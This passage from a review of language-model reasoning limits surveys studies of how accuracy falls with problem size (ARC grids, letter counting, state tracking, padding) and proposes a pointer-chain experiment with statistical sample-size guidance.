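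| Small fall or a rise | Graph colouring, cryptarithmetic | OpenAI's GPT-OSS fell from 100% to 77% as graphs grew from 12 to 40 nodes |

In N-Queens, the solver must place n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In a matrix-chain problem, the solver must find the order of multiplying several matrices that takes the least computation. In cryptarithmetic, letters stand for digits in a sum. GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% on cryptarithmetic as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger problems of this type may contain more structure that helps a solver.

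The difficulty of a task for conventional algorithms doesn't predict which pattern the task follows. Matrix chains have an efficient standard algorithm, yet models collapsed at 7 to 10 matrices. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for graph colouring in general, but accuracy there held up fairly well. The sizes tested also affect the pattern. A 4 × 4 Sudoku has 16 cells and a 9 × 9 one has 81, so a large difference in accuracy between them doesn't show that accuracy falls over a narrow range of sizes.

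BeyondBench leaves out problems whose shortest solution would not fit within a model's output budget, and sets aside 15% of that budget for reasoning. This avoids the impossible puzzles that critics found in the Apple study, but it doesn't rule out truncation, because a reasoning model may need far more than 15% of its budget to find a short answer.

### A proposed formula for the threshold

For the tasks with sudden falls, Srivastava and colleagues propose that accuracy collapses at about

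threshold = 0.7 × log₂(context length)

reasoning steps. A model with a window of 32,768 tokens would fail at 10.5 steps, one with 131,072 tokens at 11.9, and one with 1,048,576 tokens at 14. They see this as a possible fundamental relationship between context size and reasoning depth, and suggest that larger windows could bring sudden improvements.

The evidence for the formula is weak, and it isn't clear what counts as a step. Srivastava and colleagues measure Sudoku by the number of empty cells (30 to 50 in their puzzles) and Tower of Hanoi by the logarithm of the number of moves, which is about the number of disks. By that measure, a model with a 131,072-token window should manage nearly 12 disks, but most open-weight models failed at 6. If a step is a single move, the same model should fail before finishing a 4-disk puzzle, which takes 15 moves, but most open-weight models solved 4-disk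 puzzles.

The logarithm also makes the formula hard to test. A 32-fold increase in the window raises the predicted threshold by only a third, so thresholds unrelated to the window could appear to fit. Newer and larger models often have longer windows too, but might do better for other reasons. Srivastava and colleagues give no error range for the 0.7.

The paper's own results include a more direct comparison. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium comes in versions with context windows of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, for which the formula predicts thresholds of about 8.4 and 11.9. The two versions scored 14.7% and 15.9% on the hard tasks, a difference within the margin of error. This isn't decisive, because BeyondBench adjusts some problem sizes to a model's token budget, so the longer-window version may have faced larger problems. But that adjustment could also create a spurious link between window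 size and threshold.

### Simulating simple machines

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of difficulty, the Chomsky hierarchy. It sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by the machine needed to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages need a stack, context-sensitive ones need memory proportional to the input's length, and recursively enumerable ones may need unlimited memory.

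The ChomskyBench benchmark has 115 tasks. In one, the model reads a description of a machine and must report how many steps the machine takes on the input "abba", what state it stops in and how many marks of each kind it makes. The answer is a few values, but the simulation that produces them can be much longer.

Dong and colleagues report that accuracy falls steadily up the Chomsky hierarchy, with a cliff between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Their figures support this only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 24% on the harder type of context-free language to 7% on context-sensitive languages. GPT-5 showed no such drop, scoring 25% on regular languages, 7% and 19% on the two types of context-free language, 21% on context-sensitive languages and 22% on recursively enumerable ones. Each class has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a few answers can create or remove a cliff.

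There is also no reason to expect accuracy to fall steadily from one level of the hierarchy to the next when inputs are short. The hierarchy describes what a machine needs to handle strings of any length, and a short string from a context-sensitive language may take fewer steps than a long one from a regular language. Input length had a clearer effect. Every model's accuracy dropped sharply as the strings got longer.

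Many of DeepSeek V3.1's failures were on tasks that it could sometimes solve. It solved 12.5% of the tasks on an average attempt, but 39.1% at least once in 32 attempts. Taking its most common answer raised accuracy only to 17.4%, because a wrong answer was more frequent than the right one on most of the tasks that it could sometimes solve.

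## Larger inputs under an unchanged rule

Deeper proofs and graph problems usually come with longer prompts, so they can't isolate the effect of prompt length. Some researchers have therefore made the input larger while keeping the rule the same. In the simplest experiments, the answer is a single number however long the input is.

### Grid size in ARC puzzles

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be up to 30 × 30 cells. Language models usually receive them as rows of digits, one digit for each colour.

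Bober-Irizar (2024), writing as anokas in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, grouped 400 puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before OpenAI's o3, and especially those before o1, did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells. o3 struggled above about 4,096. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,024 cells, so a model gains many points at once when its limit passes that size, even if it has become only moderately better at handling large grids.

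Both thresholds are now outdated, and the second comes from a December 2024 version of o3 that OpenAI never released. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version differed from the public one and had been trained on 75% of the first ARC dataset. Practice with the format may have helped it with large grids.

Larger puzzles might have harder rules. To check, Bober-Irizar used results from a study in which about ten people attempted each puzzle, and found that their success did not depend on grid size. But those people saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, and Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) that the same puzzle is much harder for people when it is written as digits. The human results suggest that larger puzzles don't have harder rules, but they don't suggest that people would handle size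 better than models if they had to read the same input.

In a more direct test, Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column, turning each cell into a 2 × 2 block. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 39 of the original puzzles on the first attempt, but it solved only 8 of them after enlargement. Luck explains little of this drop, because the 39 came from 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test. It therefore repeated its success about 68% of the time at the original size, compared with 21% at the larger size.

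The enlarged puzzles also needed answers with four times as many cells. Even the largest ARC answer takes only about 1,800 tokens, so a token limit is unlikely to explain the errors, but the model still has to keep every row aligned. Bober-Irizar saw o3 find what looked like the right rule and then skip a row or write a grid of the wrong size. The experiment therefore can't distinguish errors in reading a large grid from errors in writing the answer.

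### Reading the grid and applying the rule

*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) avoids long answers by asking which quarter of a grid contains an X. The grids ranged from 2 × 2 to 300 × 300. All four models did well on small grids. On the largest, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell to 20–30%, about chance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to about 60%. The models usually named the quarter that matched where they had located the X, but they had located it incorrectly. Misreading the grid can therefore cause failures even when the answer is short and the rule is simple, although a 300 × 300 grid has a hundred times as many cells as the largest ARC grid.

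The misreadings can be small. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe grids from five puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The model placed one dot a column too far to the right when the text listed the grid row by row without separators, and put two dots in the wrong row when the text listed it column by column. A format with punctuation between cells gave a perfect score on four puzzles. On the largest puzzle, a 30 × 30 grid, no format scored above 50 out of 100, but that grid also had the most intricate pattern.

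Wen and colleagues then had the model write down the rule for one puzzle in one call and apply it in another. Giving the model both text and an image raised the median share of correct cells by about 0.2 over text alone. Since the format changed in both calls, the gain could have come from writing a better rule or from applying the rule more accurately.

Models can misread small grids too. Wang, Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4o the 5 × 5 grids of Mini-ARC as images. Having the model describe each grid in words before looking for the rule raised its success rate from 8% to 20%. The researchers also read the model's reasoning in 44 failures without this step and traced 39 to misperceived grids. The result supports the view that ARC scores partly measure perception, but it can't explain a threshold in grid size.

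On some grid tasks, accuracy does not fall as the grid grows. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the result of a single move in a small grid world with 96% to 100% accuracy, and did no worse at 16 × 16 than at 5 × 5. Even the larger grid has only 256 cells, and the result of one move depends on very few of them.

Newer models score much higher on ARC. The public o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 54%. These overall scores don't show whether large grids are still harder. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 generated puzzles that makes this easier to test, because it covers every grid size from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30. For current models, the most detailed evidence on size comes from Dai and Fan's counting study, which also includes grid tasks.

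### Finding the point where counting fails

Dai and Fan asked each model a single question at each length. The first wrong answer is a poor measure of the limit, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models with reasoning both on and off.)

They instead assumed that the model is right at a rate p₁ up to some length and at a lower rate p₂ beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. Suppose there are n answers, with c₁ correct among the first k and c₂ correct among the rest. The log-likelihood of a boundary after the k-th answer is

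ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

where p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The counting capacity is the length at which ℓ is highest. Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if two rates improve the log-likelihood over a single rate by more than ln n, which guards against finding boundaries in noise.

This formula assumes a sudden step, so a good fit can't show that the drop is sudden. To measure the drop's width, ten models were scanned five more times near the boundary and the answers were pooled. Accuracy fell from at least 80% to at most 20% over a median of 26 letters, about a tenth of the capacity. For Claude Fable 5, the drop ran from 313 letters to 345.

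Errors that accumulate at a constant rate can't produce such a steep fall. If every letter had the same independent risk of error, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% only when the row became 7.2 times longer, but Fable 5's accuracy fell that far when the row became only 1.1 times longer. Raju and Netrapalli's threshold model can be that steep only if q is about 150, more than ten times any value they fitted to other tasks. The risk of losing count must rise abruptly near the boundary.

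The boundary is fairly stable across scans, but a single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. The table shows some larger differences.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
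| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, holds the record of 627, while the more recent Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 begin to miscount at less than a third of that length. Across all the models, the median capacity rose from 35 for 2023 releases to 56 for 2026 releases. Over the same period, the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

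### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking that the setting had taken effect. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. But capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

Sixteen of the 77 had run out of tokens with reasoning on, so truncation might have hidden a gain. Dai and Fan tested these again with a cap of 32,768 tokens, four times the original. Their capacity rose by a median of about a dozen letters, which moved the overall median change from zero to one letter. For ten of the sixteen, the new test still gave only a lower limit on capacity. Eight of those kept running out of tokens, on rows of 40 to 100 letters. Listing a letter takes only three or four tokens, so these models had room to write out the row many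 times over, but they were mostly checking and rechecking.

The written reasoning often had little to do with the answer. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 traces that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 247 traces, the model numbered letters in its own copy of the row, which no longer matched the original. One model continued to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual letters. Another stopped its tally at 93 and said it would settle on 198, which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the classification may miss steps that were not shown.

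### Symbols, separators and the form of the answer

A model with a general method for counting would count any symbol equally well. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on eleven combinations of symbol and separator, and some combinations made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The same change reduced the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning from 370 to 42, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was almost unaffected.

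Differences between models still accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats for only 6%. The first figure depends on which models are included. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, model differences accounted for 39% and format differences for 30%. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within the 16 models, which is good evidence that the models don't fail at a fixed input length in tokens.

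The form of the answer mattered less. Dai and Fan asked for the count in digits, in words, as separate digits, or as its last digit alone, and these changes did not move the boundary in a consistent direction. Beyond its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a count exactly 100 too low, in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary digits and 31 of 62 with words. The last digit was usually correct. The model had apparently dropped 100 from the count before it wrote the answer, perhaps in its reasoning text.

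The copying test involves no arithmetic. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows exactly up to 420 letters, not far above its counting capacity of 352. Claude Sonnet 5 managed 448, about five times its counting capacity. Past these points, one model deleted blocks of letters and the other inserted extra ones. The models could therefore lose track of a row even without arithmetic. But the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 shows that copying and counting don't share a single limit.

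### Following the count inside a model

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open-weight models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear readout, to predict how many letters the prompt contained. For rows within a model's capacity, the readout from an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. The readout from the last layer was less accurate.

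Beyond the boundary, the early readout still rose as the row got longer, though more slowly than before, while the readout from the last layer fell. Some information about the count therefore remained in the early layers but did not reach the answer. No readout was exact past the boundary, however, so the early layers did not hold a perfect count.

A readout can also find information that the model doesn't use. Dai and Fan therefore shifted the count signal in the models' internal values and checked whether the answer changed. Shifting it at the final token had almost no effect, but shifting it at every letter, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models.

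They then replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve letters with states from a row of a different length. Models often continued from the other row's total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20. These models seem to keep a running total along the row, at least partly, rather than relying only on a fresh look at the whole row at the end. All six models have capacities below about 75, so models that count to several hundred may work differently.

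### Counting, grids and values with names

To connect counting with ARC, Dai and Fan wrote six tasks using rows and grids of digits. In one, the model must imagine recolouring part of a grid and then count the cells of a certain colour. On the two grid tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered mostly correctly up to counts of 334 and 340 cells, close to its counting capacity. Grids of those sizes contained about 72 and 85 separate regions.

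But three other current models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, each failed at least one of the six tasks at the smallest size, where the answer was four, although they score better on ARC-AGI-2 than their counting capacity would predict. Dai and Fan suspect that an unfamiliar format caused the failures. Most wrong answers in such failures were within three of the correct one, but nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing the format. Across 29 models, counting capacity helped predict performance on the six tasks, but a typical model's performance differed from the prediction by a factor of more than four.

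The models usually do better when they can give the running value a name. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of 299 pointers, more than three times the number of letters it could count. But Gemini 3.7 Flash began to fail at 276 updates to a running total, below its limit for counting letters. In another task, four objects repeatedly swapped places and the model had to say where they ended up. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could follow in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

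Dai and Fan propose that counting measures an ability they call "task modeling", which means keeping a summary that changes at every step and that no single token records. They found that counting capacity correlates with the length of tasks that models can complete in tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, after adjusting for general ability. The partial correlation was 0.74, but it is based on 24 models and came from a search through 66 benchmarks. They say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

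### Long histories with short answers

Finding a fact in a long text is a different skill from working out the combined result of a series of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models. One task describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, followed by a long list of swaps. The model must say where the balls on one table end up. In other tasks, the model tracks coins, market orders, commands or changes to computer code. A longer history contains more changes, but the answer usually takes fewer than ten tokens and the number of cups stays the same.

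The table compares inputs of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The state-tracking figures average six tasks and show how many standard deviations a model scored above or below the mean across all models and lengths. Simple strategies, such as guessing or assuming nothing had changed, scored −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.40 at the longer one.

| Model | Recall, 8K | Recall, 128K | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K |
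|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 99% | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base | 96% | 98% | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| Kimi Linear, base | 99% | 98% | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 38% | 0.51 | −0.45 |

The first three models could still find a fact in the longest input, but their state tracking fell close to the level of the simple strategies. The older Llama model got much worse at both. Commercial models did better but also declined, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 2.07 to 1.28 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.04 to 0.82. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were often no better than the simple strategies on cups, coins and market orders, though their recall was still nearly perfect.

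These results don't separate input length from the number of steps, since both grow with the history. In the cup task, only about one swap in a hundred involves the table in question, so a model could pick out those swaps and ignore the rest. Yen and colleagues found that many models instead worked through every operation until they ran out of tokens, so the failure depends on the model's method as well as on the problem.

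Yen and colleagues varied the reasoning allowance from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Scores sometimes improved up to 16,000 but not beyond. They conclude that more thinking does not help, which slightly overstates the result. A model that writes out every swap in a 128,000-token history can't finish in 32,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how it would perform with enough tokens to finish.

Scores also depend on the kind of change. In the coin task, players add or remove coins and sometimes swap whole piles. Raising the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, with input length held constant, lowered scores by as much as half on shorter inputs. Additions can be totalled in any order, but a swap changes which pile later additions affect. At 128,000 tokens, scores were around 60% on both versions, lower than the score from simply reporting the starting numbers.

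### Padding an unchanged problem

A padding experiment adds irrelevant text to a problem without changing the problem itself, so a larger number of steps can't explain any drop in accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) used whitespace as padding to avoid distracting the models. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, performance fell by as much as 20% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for Mistral 7B. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 remained perfect on one of the tasks, and Gemini improved by 8.6% on school mathematics problems.

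Whitespace was an unusual kind of padding in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), which compared several kinds on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

| Padding, about 4,096 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Hiding the padding text, or "masking" it, stops the model from attending to it but keeps the real content at its original positions. This leaves long gaps between positions, which never occur in training. On a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, masked padding lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same text left visible did not lower it. Drops under masking or whitespace therefore shouldn't be attributed to length alone.

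Neutral padding also had little effect on counting. When Dai and Fan put up to 20,000 tokens of neutral instructions before the letters, none of the answers they checked from one Claude model changed, including its first mistake. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash read a passage and answered a question about it before counting, and their capacities stayed at 90% and 103% of the usual values. But adding a few dozen letters to the row can make nearly all answers wrong, so the number of items to count matters far more than the prompt's total length.

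The extra rules in the Prolog study and the distracting facts in the maze experiments suggest that padding can hurt performance more when it resembles the relevant text. A large table or rule set may therefore be difficult because it contains many possible matches, while unrelated prose of the same length may be easy to ignore.

### What a one-number answer rules out

When the answer is a single number, the model doesn't have to write out a long solution, but it can still run out of room to reason. That risk largely disappears when the model answers immediately, as many did in the counting study with reasoning turned off, because a three-digit answer takes only a few tokens. Counting also requires only a shallow circuit, although the model must carry a lot of information forward. A cliff in immediate counting therefore points to a failure to register the items or keep their total, and the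 internal readouts suggest that the total itself degrades.

Identical items may be a special case because a model can't use them to keep its place. In a list of swaps, it can write down the result of the fortieth swap and find its place again by looking for the names involved. This difference explains why reasoning helps a lot with swaps but little with counting. Putting other symbols between identical items does not remove the difficulty. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count 326 matching digits scattered among others, slightly fewer than in a uniform row, and the six open-weight models also did worse on mixed rows.

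The median capacity of 50 is therefore a poor estimate of how many named customers or numbered steps a model can handle. It may be more relevant to ARC, where one background colour often fills large areas and doubling the grid makes every run of identical digits twice as long.

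## How to design a test that separates the explanations

In most experiments so far, making the problem larger changed at least two things at once. In the pointer task that Dai and Fan used, for example, the table had as many entries as the chain had links, so a longer chain also meant a longer prompt. A better test would vary input length, serial depth and answer length independently. A literature search found no published experiment that does this, so the design below is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents.

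### Published designs that come close

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the explanations. Each of its puzzles describes a few people, with details such as sock colour, and then gives a series of statements that change those details. At the end, the model must report one detail of one person. The researchers varied, in combination, the number of statements (20 to 250), the share of statements that affect that person (5% to 95%) and the complexity of the people and rules.

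Among the 22 reasoning models, the number of statements had the largest effect. Increasing it from 20 to 50 lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs from 89% to 66%, but GPT-5's only from 100% to 98%. More statements usually mean more relevant changes as well as more text. The design can partly separate the number of relevant changes from the length of the text, since 20 statements at 95% relevance contain 19 relevant changes and 250 statements at 5% contain about 12. But the answer is always short, and longer puzzles left less room for reasoning because the prompt and reply had to share 32,000 tokens.

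*DySCO* (2026) varies the length of the input while keeping the path that models must find at four links. As the list containing the path grew to 32,000 tokens, the share of correct links fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) uses statistical adjustment instead. Across four models, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reasoning depth within a task lowered scores by 1.60 percentage points, about the same as the corresponding increase in context length (1.66 points). Such adjustments depend on the statistical model being right, whereas setting each factor directly requires fewer assumptions.

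### A grid of pointer tasks

The proposed test uses a shuffled table of n entries such as "K7 leads to Q2". The entries form one closed loop, so every item leads to exactly one other item and the chain has no end for a model to spot. The same table can therefore be used for chains of different lengths. The loop should be more than twice as long as the longest chain, because otherwise a model might find a shorter route by going backward. In a loop of 500 items, for example, going 400 links forward leads to the same place as going 100 links backward.

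When the task is to follow a chain of links, the prompt can ask for either the last item or the whole path, which changes the length of the answer but not the depth of the problem. To get a long answer without depth, the prompt can list 400 items in random order and ask where each one leads. This takes as many look-ups as a chain of 400 links, but no look-up depends on another.

| Task | Look-ups | Serial depth, link by link | Items in the answer | Answer tokens |
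|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 400 separate look-ups | 400 | 1 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Chain of 400 links, last item | 400 | 400 | 1 | 4 |
| Chain of 400 links, whole path | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |

The experimenter runs each task with 1,000 and with 8,000 entries, or roughly 10,000 and 80,000 tokens at about ten tokens per entry. These sizes are a starting point. Dai and Fan found that three current models made no errors on single look-ups in tables of up to 1,000 entries, while Claude Sonnet 5 began to fail on chains of about 300 links. A pilot run would show whether to use longer or shorter chains for a given model.

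The next table gives the predictions for a model that may reason before it answers. Each column assumes that one explanation is the only cause and is strong enough to matter at these sizes. The column for replies that end too soon also assumes that the model uses about the same number of tokens for every look-up.

| Task and number of entries | Reply ends too soon | Long answers are unreliable | Long input is misread | Too many dependent steps | Small errors add up |
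|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look-up, 1,000 | high | high | high | high | high |
| One look-up, 8,000 | high | high | low | high | high |
| 400 separate look-ups, 1,000 | low | low | high | high | low |
| 400 separate look-ups, 8,000 | low | low | low | high | low |
| Last item of chain, 1,000 | low | high | high | low | low |
| Last item of chain, 8,000 | low | high | low | low | low |
| Whole path, 1,000 | low | low | high | low | low |
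| Whole path, 8,000 | low | low | low | low | low |

Truncation and accumulated errors predict the same pattern because both depend on the number of look-ups. Repeating the test with double the token budget helps to separate them. For a chain of 400 links, a cap of 64,000 tokens allows 160 tokens per link, and a cap of 128,000 allows 320. In Dai and Fan's counting study, six reasoning models wrote between 9 and 230 tokens per letter. A model that wrote 230 tokens per link would need 92,000 tokens, which only the larger cap allows. If truncation caused its failures, its accuracy should recover under that cap. Failures from accumulated errors should remain, unless the model uses the extra tokens to check its work.

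Real results will probably mix several causes, so the experimenter needs to test every combination of table size and number of look-ups. Suppose the larger table raises the risk of error per look-up from 0.01% to 0.2%. A single look-up would still succeed 99.8% of the time, but success on 400 look-ups would fall from 96% to 45%. An experimenter who varied table size only for single look-ups would conclude that it hardly mattered.

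Turning reasoning off gives a sharper test of serial depth. A model asked for the last item must then follow the whole chain before writing anything, and GPT-5.4 managed only seven steps on a similar task. A model asked for the whole path can use each item it writes to find the next. The 1,600-token answer should therefore be easier than the 4-token one if depth is the obstacle, and harder if answer length is. Since most models would fail at 400 links without reasoning, this version should also include chains of 2 to 50 links.

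### Copying, padding and restarting

In the first control, the model is given the correct 400-item path and has to copy it. The answer is the same as in the whole-path task, but copying requires no look-ups in the table. If the model makes as many mistakes when copying as when finding the path, the difficulty is in writing the list. If it copies perfectly, the failures must come from either finding the links or combining that work with writing.

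The second control changes what makes the prompt long. One version adds 7,000 irrelevant entries to the 1,000-entry table, and another adds 70,000 tokens of ordinary prose. Both versions keep the same path and spread its entries throughout the prompt. If only the extra entries reduce accuracy, the problem is competition between similar entries. If the prose reduces accuracy as much, prompt length itself matters.

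Even the number of entries may be too crude a measure of this competition. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models tables of 80 rules for moving between states. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still right after 50 steps in every run when the table had 40 states with two possible actions in each, but only about half the time when it had two states with 40 actions in each. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble picking one rule from 40 that began the same way. Each item in the pointer table should therefore have a distinct name and appear only once as a starting point.

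The third control restarts the model from a correct midpoint. The experimenter computes the item reached after 200 links, gives it to the model in a fresh prompt, and asks for the next 200 links. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split Tower of Hanoi into segments, but they started each new segment from the position the model had reached, so earlier mistakes remained.

If every link carries the same risk of error, the chance of completing 200 links is the square root of the chance of completing 400. A model that completes the full chain 36% of the time should therefore complete the second half 60% of the time, whether it restarts at link 200 or reaches that link without error in a full run. If restarted runs finish correctly 60% of the time, but full runs that were correct at link 200 do so only 40% of the time, something about the long run has made later links less reliable. The links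 themselves are no harder, because the table is random. Planting errors in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did, could then show whether the model's own mistakes contribute.

### Asking for one move of Tower of Hanoi

With Tower of Hanoi, the experimenter can also ask a short question about a long solution by requesting only move k instead of all the moves. Under the rule that Raju and Netrapalli put in their prompts, the position of the lowest 1 in the binary form of k, counted from the right, is the number of the disk that moves, counted from the smallest. Equivalently, the disk's number is one more than the number of times k must be halved to give an odd number.

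For example, with 10 disks, move 344 moves disk 4, because the lowest 1 in the binary form of 344, 101011000, is the fourth digit from the right. Dividing 344 by 16 and rounding down gives 21, the number of times disk 4 has already moved. Each disk visits the three pegs in a fixed cycle, and 21 is a multiple of 3, so disk 4 is back on the first peg. When an even number of disks is heading for the third peg, even-numbered disks go from the first peg to the third, so move 344 takes disk 4 from peg 1 to peg 3.

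The length of the answer can't explain a failure here, but a success is harder to interpret, because the model could have simulated 344 moves or used the binary rule, which appears in many descriptions of the puzzle. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that final answers alone are too little evidence of a model's ability, because a shortcut can give the same result as a step-by-step search.

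Larger values of k can reveal that a model is using the shortcut. With 20 disks, move 700,344 is also a move of disk 4. At Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move, simulating the puzzle that far would take about 7 million tokens, far more than any current model can write in one reply. A model that reliably answers such questions must be using a rule. The number of reasoning tokens should also differ, growing in proportion to k if the model simulates the moves but hardly at all if it uses the rule.

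A model can also score well by guessing. Disk 1 makes every odd-numbered move, so if the experimenter picks k at random, a model that always answers "disk 1" is right half the time. The questions should cover several disks equally often and also ask for the source and destination pegs. Another question could show the position just before move k and ask for the next move, as Pushkin and Abbé did. This tests whether the model can make a single move when it doesn't have to work out the position itself.

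*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) illustrates the danger of predictable answers. It tested 16 open-weight models on chains of up to 128 if-then rules, and most remained nearly perfect, but the correct answer was always "True". In another part of the test, a contradiction made "Indeterminate" the expected answer, and models without reasoning training scored close to zero. A habit of answering "True" would produce both results. The low scores may also partly reflect unclear instructions, because the prompt did not say how to answer when rules conflicted. In the pointer task, by contrast, a random guess among 1,000 items would be correct only 0.1% of the time.

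### What to record

| Measurement | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Why each reply ended | truncation from a model that stopped by itself |
| Reasoning tokens and answer tokens, separately | running out of room to think from running out of room to answer |
| First wrong step | errors at a constant rate from errors that become more frequent |
| Accuracy per step | one early mistake from repeated mistakes |
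| Result at double the budget | a cap that caused failures from one that did not matter |

Some providers don't make these measurements possible. Tomlinson and colleagues left Claude models out of their experiments partly because Anthropic's interface did not report the number of reasoning tokens. Some providers also show only a summary of the reasoning. The whole-path task partly avoids this problem because the answer contains every step.

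To measure accuracy per step, a program checks each link in the path against the table, even if an earlier link was wrong. A model that takes one wrong link and otherwise follows the table gets 399 of 400 links right but the final item wrong. Samiei and colleagues also distinguish a correct step from a correct run.

When the model reports only the last item, that item's position on the loop still gives some evidence about the type of error. An answer one link before or after the correct item suggests that the model followed the table but miscounted the links, while an answer far away suggests that it took a wrong link. The distinction matters because the closed loop makes the model count its steps, which adds a source of error.

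A model can also make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer correctly. Chapra and colleagues compared models' written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5% of correct answers followed faulty reasoning. The share was highest on questions about alliances and rivalries. An experimenter should therefore check the steps of successful runs as well as failed ones.

### How many attempts each cell needs

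A cell with few attempts gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a success rate p̂ in m attempts, the 95% interval is

(p̂ + z²/2m ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

With 5 successes in 25 attempts, p̂ is 0.2 and the interval runs from about 9% to 39%. With no successes in m attempts, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(m + z²), which is still 13% for 25 attempts.

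| Attempts | Interval if 20% succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9% to 39% | 13% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 4% |
| 200 | 15% to 26% | 2% |

Comparing two cells takes more data than estimating one. If the true success rates are 60% and 40%, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors with 25 attempts per cell and 2.9 with 100.

Stopping a test early can also create a false threshold. For the smaller models, Islam and colleagues stopped increasing problem size once accuracy in 20 trials fell below 95%, so two errors ended the test. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would make at least two errors in 20 trials about 26% of the time.

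A reasonable minimum for the pointer grid is 100 different tables per cell, with the same tables used for every task. The eight cells would require 800 replies and about 36 million input tokens, not counting the controls and the repeat at double the budget.

### What remains hard to separate

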